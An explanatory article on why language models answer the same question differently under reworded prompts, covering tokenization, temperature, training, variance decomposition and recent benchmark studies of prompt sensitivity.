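# Why a language model can answer a question in one wording and fail it in another, and why such failures are hard to attribute

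## How a prompt becomes an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their accuracy can depend on things that should not matter. A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone swaps a word for a synonym, places the question after a long document, or asks it again.

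The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. A prompt perturbation is a change to the prompt that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes under such perturbations. When a perturbation leads to a wrong answer, the cause is hard to trace, partly because several stages of processing, and several organisations and people, contribute to every answer.

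The English band Oasis played its first gig in August 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A question about this fact can name the band and ask for the venue ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") or name the venue and ask for the band ("Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate how a model can succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

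### From text to logits

Before a prompt reaches the model, separate software called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters (in practice, bytes), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models that anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, some of which only mark the format of a chat.

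Tokenizers sometimes split text where a reader would not expect. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a 12-word German title that takes up 27 tokens. Capital letters can also change how a word is split. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" after a space as one token, but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into two, "Any" and "how". The model then receives a different sequence of numbers because of a change a reader would hardly notice.

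The model then replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the token inside the network. The embeddings pass through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights and combines the results at each position with those at earlier positions, so the result at the end of the prompt depends on the whole prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and similar adjustable numbers.

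These weights stay fixed while the model answers, so rewording a question changes only the numbers that flow through the network. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends. Fixed weights also make controlled experiments possible. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep the model, the task material and the method of choosing tokens the same and vary only the instructions, so that they can trace differences in the output to the instructions.

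The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Logits can be negative and do not add up to a fixed total, so a further step converts them into probabilities.

### From logits to a choice

That step is the softmax function. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random, the probability of token i is

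p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. *Large Language Models*, a chapter in an earlier draft of the same textbook, works this through for the text "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
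|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_a − z_b) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature T. The logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", which makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely at T = 1 and about 20 times as likely at T = 0.1. Temperature does not change which token is most likely, so lowering it helps only if the right token already has the highest logit, and otherwise makes the model produce the same error more consistently.

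The system that runs the model now picks one token. It can draw at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token. Operators choose the second method by setting the temperature to zero. The system treats this setting as a special case because the formula cannot divide by zero. An identical prompt should then always give an identical answer, though tiny rounding differences between runs can change it.

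The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Each token therefore becomes part of the input for all later choices, and the basic procedure has no step for replacing a token once it is chosen.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after the question about the Boardwalk, a model gives the token "Oasis" a probability of 0.50, the token "The" 0.40, and tokens that lead to wrong answers the remaining 0.10. After "The", the most likely next token is "Stone", at 0.60, which leads to the Stone Roses, another Manchester band that played at the club. The sentence ends correctly ("The band was Oasis") with probability 0.30 and in some other error with probability 0.10. The overall chance of a right answer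 is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.62. At temperature zero, the model always answers "Oasis".

Suppose a slight rewording lowers the probability of "Oasis" to 0.44 and raises that of "The" to 0.46, with everything else unchanged. If the system samples at random, the chance of a right answer hardly changes, at about 0.58 (0.44 + 0.46 × 0.30). At temperature zero, the answer changes to the Stone Roses in every run, although the correct answer is still more probable across all possible continuations.

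### Training, and "thinking" before the answer

The weights come from training, which is mostly next-token prediction. In pretraining, the developer (the organisation that trains the model) runs text through the network, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Facts enter the model as a by-product, because the penalty after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" is lower if the weights somehow favour "Virginia Woolf".

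A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a request for a French translation of "The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers address this in post-training, which commonly has three parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to tens or hundreds of thousands of sample instructions. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. The third part is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers.

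None of these parts guarantees true answers. Even the preferred response in a pair can be inaccurate. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair in which the preferred answer to whether ketchup counts as a smoothie is false, and whoever chose it merely judged it less bad than the other answer.

Many recent models also produce "thinking" before the answer. Calderon and colleagues use the term for any technique that draws out intermediate computation before the final answer, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning or the model has been trained to generate thought tokens by itself. The same loop described above produces these tokens and adds them to the text, so the answer depends on them as it depends on the prompt. For the Boardwalk question, a model might first produce the names of some Manchester bands of the period, which then affect the logits for "Oasis". This can help, but a false statement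 early in the thinking also becomes part of the input.

### What the prompt contains

The user's question is often a small part of the prompt. Most products put a system prompt before it, which sets the model's role and tone and which the user normally does not see. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product or service, can add its own instructions and a few worked examples. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, along with any documents the user has attached or a search tool has fetched. If the model calls a search engine while working, the results go into the same text.

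*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the text that surrounds a question to OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A system message identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, states the current date and sets the level of reasoning. Any instructions from the deployer come in a separate message before the question. With such a format, two people who type the same question on different days send different prompts, because the date has changed.

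### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model wrongly answers "The Stone Roses". This could be a stochastic failure, which appears in only some runs of an identical prompt. It could be a context-dependent failure, which appears under only some wordings or contexts of the question, even though the correct answer is the same in all of them. Or it could be a persistent error, which appears under nearly every wording and in nearly every run.

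The table below gives invented counts of wrong answers for three imaginary models, each with ten runs of three wordings.

| Wording | Model A (stochastic) | Model B (context-dependent) | Model C (persistent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The Boardwalk club hosted the first gig of which famous band? | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
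| Name the famous band whose first gig took place at the Boardwalk club. | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A user who tries the top wording once and gets a wrong answer could be dealing with any of the three models. Model A gives a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.3, and models B and C do so practically every time, so one wrong answer is weak evidence against A. Asking again is a better test for A, which would produce three wrong answers in a row with a probability of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03. The user can't tell B from C by repeating the same wording, however many times, and would have to change it.

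A failure can be both stochastic and context-dependent, as when a model fails in eight runs out of ten under one wording and in two out of ten under another. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs, which can make an unstable answer look settled.

The correct answer to the question from band to venue is the Boardwalk, not Oasis, so a model that gets it right and the reverse question wrong does not, strictly, show a context-dependent failure. The comparison is still informative. Calderon and colleagues note that a wrong answer could mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it in response to that question. Even if a model persistently gets wrong which band played at the Boardwalk, the connection may still be in its weights.

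### Where the cause may lie

A failure may come from the training data, the model's design and training, its deployment, the user's prompt, or more than one of these. For example, the training data may contain few texts about Oasis's first gig, or false ones, or texts that nearly always mention the band before the club.

Even with the same data, the developer's choice of tokenizer, network size and post-training examples affects the logits. A model may still give "The Stone Roses" a higher score under some wordings, even if the fact appeared often enough in its training data.

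Deployment covers what happens between the finished model and the user, including the computers that run the service. The deployer writes instructions, sets the temperature, decides whether the model thinks before it answers, and may connect it to a search tool, which can fetch a page about the wrong club. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a hospital or shop that builds a product on somebody else's model controls the deployment but not the weights.

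A fault in the user's prompt can be easy to miss. The question about the Boardwalk does not specify the city. Sheffield also had a club of that name, and the Clash played their first gig there when it was called the Black Swan. A model that answers "the Clash" has not given the answer the user wanted, but adding "in Manchester" to the question would have ruled that answer out.

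## How often a change of wording changes the answer

In an early and much-cited study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. These changes moved a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks, according to Su, Zhang and colleagues in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025). In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues instead paraphrased the instructions for each task. Paraphrasing alone could reverse the order in which models ranked, according to Kostić, Fallon and colleagues in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026).

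Su and colleagues tested the effect of changing a single character. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and often put a few solved examples before each question. Su and colleagues tried 30 different characters between these examples, such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark. But its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice, and the gap between the extremes is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary change.

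### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, applied many kinds of change to the same questions. They published the work in March 2026 and revised the figures in October. The revised version covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models.

The changes fall into four groups. The first changes individual words through typos, extra spaces, splitting words in two or running them together, and dropping small words such as "of" and "to". The second adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the text. The third adds wording to the prompt, such as a role for the model to play, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. The fourth consists of paraphrases by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, changed the sentence structure, or reworded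 the text without restriction.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. They had another model check 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it found five that failed this test.

The table below gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for five of the eight models. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

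| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on the unaltered questions, and GPT-5 averaged 74.0%. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Claude's largest drop, 6.5 points, came from adding runs of up to ten extra spaces at random places in the text. Each drop comes from the worst change in its group, so a typical change lowers scores less. The typos are also much denser than most people's, because the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of one.

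Padding was the most damaging change for several of the open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the text had five quotation marks at either end. Because models react differently, a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

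Reasoning before answering helped only a little. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Its score fell by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it.

Paraphrasing, the change most like two people asking the same question in their own words, lowered most models' scores only slightly. Apart from GPT-5, no model lost more than 1.2 points, and two of the Llama models improved slightly. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle free rewording well, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to process than the originals because they use more standard language. If the second explanation is right, paraphrases written by people could lower scores more.

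GPT-5's score fell by 4.6 to 5.7 points with each of the three types of paraphrase, but these results are hard to interpret. The loss differed greatly between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the worst type runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Nearly every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.2. Such similar losses across different changes suggest that something else contributed, such as differences between runs or in the form of the answers. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting not everyone uses.

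Kostić and colleagues found that changing the vocabulary had a much larger effect. They tested 23 models at temperature zero and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the questions, either by substituting synonyms or by rearranging sentences without changing the words. On MMLU, substituting synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points with synonyms, whereas in *Brittlebench* it lost 0.8 points when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary.

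A likely reason for this difference is that Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, they changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the established name of Maslow's theory, and a psychology student might also hesitate over the new version. Part of the 7.7 points therefore comes from losing technical terms, which carry information that their synonyms do not.

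Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU in this study, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy lost. This may be partly because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. On the two other benchmarks, which test reading comprehension and clinical advice, larger models tended to lose less. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may give different results.

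### How much depends on the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traces much of the reported prompt sensitivity to the way evaluators score answers. For example, a program that expects the letter "B" may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the text of option B instead. If a rewording leads the model to do this more often, measured accuracy falls even though the model still picks the right option.

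Some results from the other studies fit this explanation. In the reading comprehension test, where the model finds the answer in a passage, Kostić and colleagues scored each answer in several ways. With synonyms, Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.1 points when its answer had to match the reference exactly, but only 1.9 when a similarity measure gave credit for other phrasings. The loss was smaller on the similarity measure for 22 of the 23 models. But this measure also gives some credit to wrong answers, so it would fall less even if this explanation were wrong.

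*Brittlebench* may be open to the same objection. A program extracts the chosen letter from a marked place in the response, and it presumably marks the answer wrong if it can't find one. The separate analysis of reasoning excluded such cases. In that analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 92.0% of the unaltered questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The three word-level changes lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The analyses may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the loss could come from the form of the answers.

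A person will recognise the right option in an unexpected format, but a deployer's software may fail to parse it, and then the format itself is a failure. In an extreme case, word-level changes to the prompts in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, cut the score of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken-up words from the prompts into its code, which then would not run. The program's logic was often intact, but a programmer would still have had to repair the code.

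### Comparison with people

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open-weight models the same tasks with the same variations in the instructions. The people rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it, and the models did these two tasks and two others. Ten people judged each combination of text and instructions, and the models gave 100 answers for each.

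Both people and the models changed their answers when the instructions offered different labels or a different label format. Typos and a reversed order of labels affected people less than the models. This fits the large effect of typos in *Brittlebench*. It also suggests that some changes are fairer tests than others, because new labels alter the task somewhat, while a typo usually does not.

The tasks have no single correct answer. For example, "the dog ran towards me" can express joy or fear. So Li and colleagues measured how the distribution of answers shifted, and their results do not show how often rewording a factual question leads people to answer it wrongly.

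### Separating wording from chance

A drop in accuracy is a net figure. If a rewording makes a model fail on five questions and succeed on five others, accuracy stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how much the results for each question vary. They let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the version of the prompt, and split the variance of Y into two parts:

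Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E stands for an average. The first part is the variance between questions in the share of versions the model answers correctly. It is large if some questions are easy for the model and others hard. The second part is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. It is zero if the model gets each question either right in every version or wrong in every version.

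Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one question right in all four wordings and another in two of four. It is right in 6 of 8 cases. The variance of an event with probability p is p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The shares of correct answers for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, and the variance of those shares is 0.0625. The variance between wordings of the same question is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average. Wording therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance (0.125 / 0.1875), although it affects only one of the two questions.

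In *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These are shares of variance, not of answers changed, so they can be high either because wording matters a lot or because the questions differ little in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues give the second reason for MMLU, where the share was over half. Many models now do similarly well on its questions, so wording accounts for more of the remaining variation.

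The figures also contain variation between runs of an identical prompt, so a full account needs a third part, where R stands for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The second part measures how the chance of a correct answer changes with the wording, and the third measures how much the answers vary between runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate these two effects. They describe their figure for wording as an upper limit.

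In another invented example, a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in wording A and 30% in wording B, and users choose the two equally often. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first part of this variance is zero because there is only one question.

| Part | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | [(0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.6)²] / 2 | 0.09 |
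| Sampling | [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7] / 2 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |

Wording accounts for 37.5% of the variance, and the random choice of tokens accounts for the rest. If a researcher runs many wordings once each, and half behave like A and half like B, the scores will have a variance of about 0.24, all of which will appear to come from wording. The researcher has to run each wording several times to separate the effect of wording from that of random token choice.

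At temperature zero, the variance due to sampling nearly disappears, but wording can look more important. If the model is then always right with wording A and always wrong with wording B, as in the Boardwalk example, the variance due to wording rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, so their results may include such cases.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

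*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) looked more closely at individual questions than earlier studies of hallucination had. Those studies, which examined models' false or misleading statements, had found that accuracy hardly changes when the prompt does. But accuracy can stay the same even when the model gets different questions right. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts, but only 15 of those questions are the same, its accuracy is 30% both times, although 30 questions have changed between right and wrong.

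Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity: prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers to individual questions. They use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. With n questions, r versions, and G(p_i(x_k)) as the model's choice for question x_k with version p_i, it is

α = (1/n) Σ_k max_{i,j} 1[G(p_i(x_k)) ≠ G(p_j(x_k))]

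where 1[…] is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they agree. Self-consistency applies to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice.

If nine of ten versions of a question lead to option B and one leads to option C, two independently drawn versions give the same answer with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This probability is the question's self-consistency. With a split of eight and two, it falls to 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8 and prompt-sensitive if it is lower, so the first question would be prompt-agnostic and the second prompt-sensitive. Both would count towards ambiguity because a single different answer is enough, which also means that ambiguity can rise but not fall as researchers try more versions.

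The study tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical questions, the versions of the prompt differed in the order of the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point between versions, but its ambiguity was 60.5%. Ambiguity was at least 50% for five of the six models reported in the main part of the paper. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had an ambiguity of 31.0% even though its accuracy, 34.6%, was almost the same as Llama 2's.

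One question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B, which is not instruction-tuned, chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy and the presence of amoxicillin among the options. A benchmark that asks once records the same error for both models. Asking several times would alert a doctor to a problem with the first model but not the second.

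The kind of error also varied by benchmark. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic, or persistent, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT depended on the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues classify all prompt-sensitive answers as "randomness", even correct ones, because another version of the prompt could have produced a wrong answer. But their scoring involves no random draw, so the wrong answers in this group are context-dependent failures, not stochastic ones.

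The figure of over 50% includes changes from one wrong option to another, so it does not mean that half of the answers switch between right and wrong, although the abstract of an earlier workshop version, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, describes it that way. The models are also old, the newest being from the Llama 3 family of 2024, and most did poorly on Med-HALT, so many of their answers may have been little better than guesses. Instead of having the models write answers, Ganesh and colleagues calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt, adjusted for its length, and took the most probable as the model's choice. A current assistant that writes out its answer could be more stable or less.

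### Detectors and retrieval

Many hallucination detectors, which are meant to catch wrong answers automatically, use signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the tokens in the answer or disagreement between several answers to the same question. Ganesh and colleagues examined four such detectors on three benchmarks. For each of the 16 models, they compared the average detector scores for correct and incorrect answers, and then for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers.

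The detectors' scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and benchmark. They differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers in only 6 of 12, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because half of the tests for correctness were also positive, and the study compared averages rather than how well a detector sorts individual answers. The study also left out more recent detectors. But the TruthfulQA result is unsurprising, because most errors there are persistent and a model shows little uncertainty when it repeats a common misconception.

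Retrieval, in which a search tool adds relevant documents to the prompt, is a more direct remedy. Ganesh and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, using a search method that matches words in the question to words in Wikipedia. The model answered more questions both correctly and consistently, but its answers to many questions that it had previously got wrong in nearly every version now depended on the wording.

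The search was partly responsible. Different paraphrases of a question often brought up different documents, most often for questions whose answers were inconsistent. The user's wording can therefore affect the answer through both the search and the model. Search methods that compare meanings might vary less than one that matches words. Ganesh and colleagues produced the paraphrases automatically and did not check that each kept the original question's meaning, so some of the changes in documents and answers may have been justified.

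### Medical questions and gene lists

In medicine, an answer that changes with the wording of the question could cause harm. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports tests of five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on MedMCQA, a large set of medical multiple-choice questions. The tests used 100 questions for each of three conditions: unchanged, with medical synonyms such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and with a different sentence structure. The share of valid responses from GPT-3.5 fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with a different structure. The other four models showed similar declines.

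Alkaeed also describes a model that, when the question's structure was changed, diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with fluid in the lungs instead of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. But the study is weak evidence for how often this happens. Its main results table reports rates of valid responses and textual similarity, but not accuracy. The study also used only 100 questions, so a decline of three to five points is a difference of three to five responses.

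*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received the same table of statistics on 127 genes and had to pick the 20 most likely to really differ in activity between two types of tissue sample. The evidence for each gene was borderline. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero, and each model gave almost exactly the same list every time a prompt was repeated.

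She then compared the lists from two versions of the prompt. The two lists shared 17 of 20 genes for GPT-5.2, 3 for Gemini 3 and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The corresponding Jaccard indices (the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one) were 0.74, 0.08 and 1.00. Repeating only one version of the prompt would not have revealed this variation.

The two versions set slightly different tasks, though Riasat describes the difference as minor. The first tells the model to use both the size of the effect and the strength of the statistical evidence, while the second tells it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst would also produce different lists, so the low overlap between Gemini 3's lists is not necessarily an error.

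Claude Opus 4.5's perfect overlap may be the more worrying result. When Riasat gave it nearly the same task as in the first version, none of its 20 genes appeared in the reference list, which ranked the genes by statistical evidence. In another ranking task, none of the 20 names it returned in any run were in the table. The model may have made little use of the data, in which case changing the ranking instructions would have made no difference.

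## Why a small change of wording moves the probabilities

A single missing accent can change a model's answer. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a French question that requires dividing 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3 14B still chose the correct option, 300, when some of the words were missing their accents. When the researchers removed one more accent, it chose a different option, although the numbers in the question were unchanged.

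### From characters to hidden states

Tokenization is the first step at which the two versions differ. Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "first" but splits the typo "frist" into "fr" and "ist". The question "Where did Oasis play their frist gig?" then has one more token than the correct version, and every token after the typo shifts by one position. A synonym often changes the input less, because it may replace one token with another and leave the rest in place.

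Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the prompt. The final hidden state at the last position determines the logits for the next token, so two wordings that led to the same final state there would give the same probabilities.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed names and number formats in school mathematics problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and compared how a model processed the two versions layer by layer. It used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after each layer into probabilities for the next token. In one problem that Mistral 7B got wrong after the change, the probabilities for the two versions diverged sharply across the layers. In another, where the answer stayed correct, they remained almost identical. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the effect of the same type of edit can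 fade in one question and grow in another.

*TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states for program code before and after rewrites that changed the tokens, for example by altering the spacing. The states were generally most similar in the middle layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent meaning more than form. But for some spacing changes, the similarity was low even in those layers, as if the code's meaning had changed.

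### A bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the process mathematically. They treat the part of the network after a given layer as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns the logarithm of the probability of a particular next token y, usually the correct answer. If two wordings lead to the hidden states h₀ and h₁, the difference is approximately

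log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log p, lists how strongly the log probability responds to a change in each number in the hidden state. The dot product multiplies each entry by the change in the corresponding number and adds up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as linear near h₀.

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the size of the change:

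|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula uses the approximation above, so it is only as reliable as that approximation.

When the bound is large, the probability can change a lot, but it may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state has only two entries, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the rewording changes the state by (2, −1). The log probability rises by 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, which multiplies the probability by about 1.2. The gradient has length 0.5 and the change in the state has length 2.24, so the bound is their product, 1.12, which is enough to triple the probability. The log probability would rise by that much only if the change in the state pointed in the same direction as the gradient.

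Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models, using 12 templates that present the same multiple-choice question in different ways. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this, so the bound rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which the representations of pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. They think language models lack this clustering and have to learn each wording separately.

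The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu rescaled the vectors to length 1, which means no two can be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from vectors they did not rescale, so part of the growth in distance may just reflect vectors getting longer in later layers. *TokDrift* used a measure that ignores length and found the greatest similarity in the middle of the network.

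A distance of 70 is also long for a straight-line approximation, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. They found that models with a higher average bound gave less consistent answers than others in the same series, but each series had only two or three models. The largest model had 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), far fewer than the models behind today's leading assistants.

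Their steering experiment tests the role of hidden states more directly. They ran a prompt through the model up to a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state at that layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table shows the average gap in log probability between the two prompts for Qwen1.5 4B on a set of science questions.

| Where the state was replaced | Gap in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
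|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| After a quarter of the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| After half | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| After three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The gap shrank in all 11 models, and more so in later layers. It did not disappear, presumably because the researchers replaced only the state at the last position, while later layers also use the earlier positions of the original prompt. The experiment confirms that the difference between hidden states carries the effect of the wording to the output. But this was almost certain to be true, because nothing else connects the prompt to the answer. The experiment also does not explain why the states differ. Researchers need other tools, such as attribution graphs, to trace the steps behind a particular answer.

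The original gap, a factor of 12, probably overstates the effect of ordinary rewording. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. When a template stops after the last option, a model may well produce something other than a letter first, which lowers the probability of the correct letter even if the model would choose the right option a few tokens later. This may also be why the template affected the logits more than the question did in nearly all the models.

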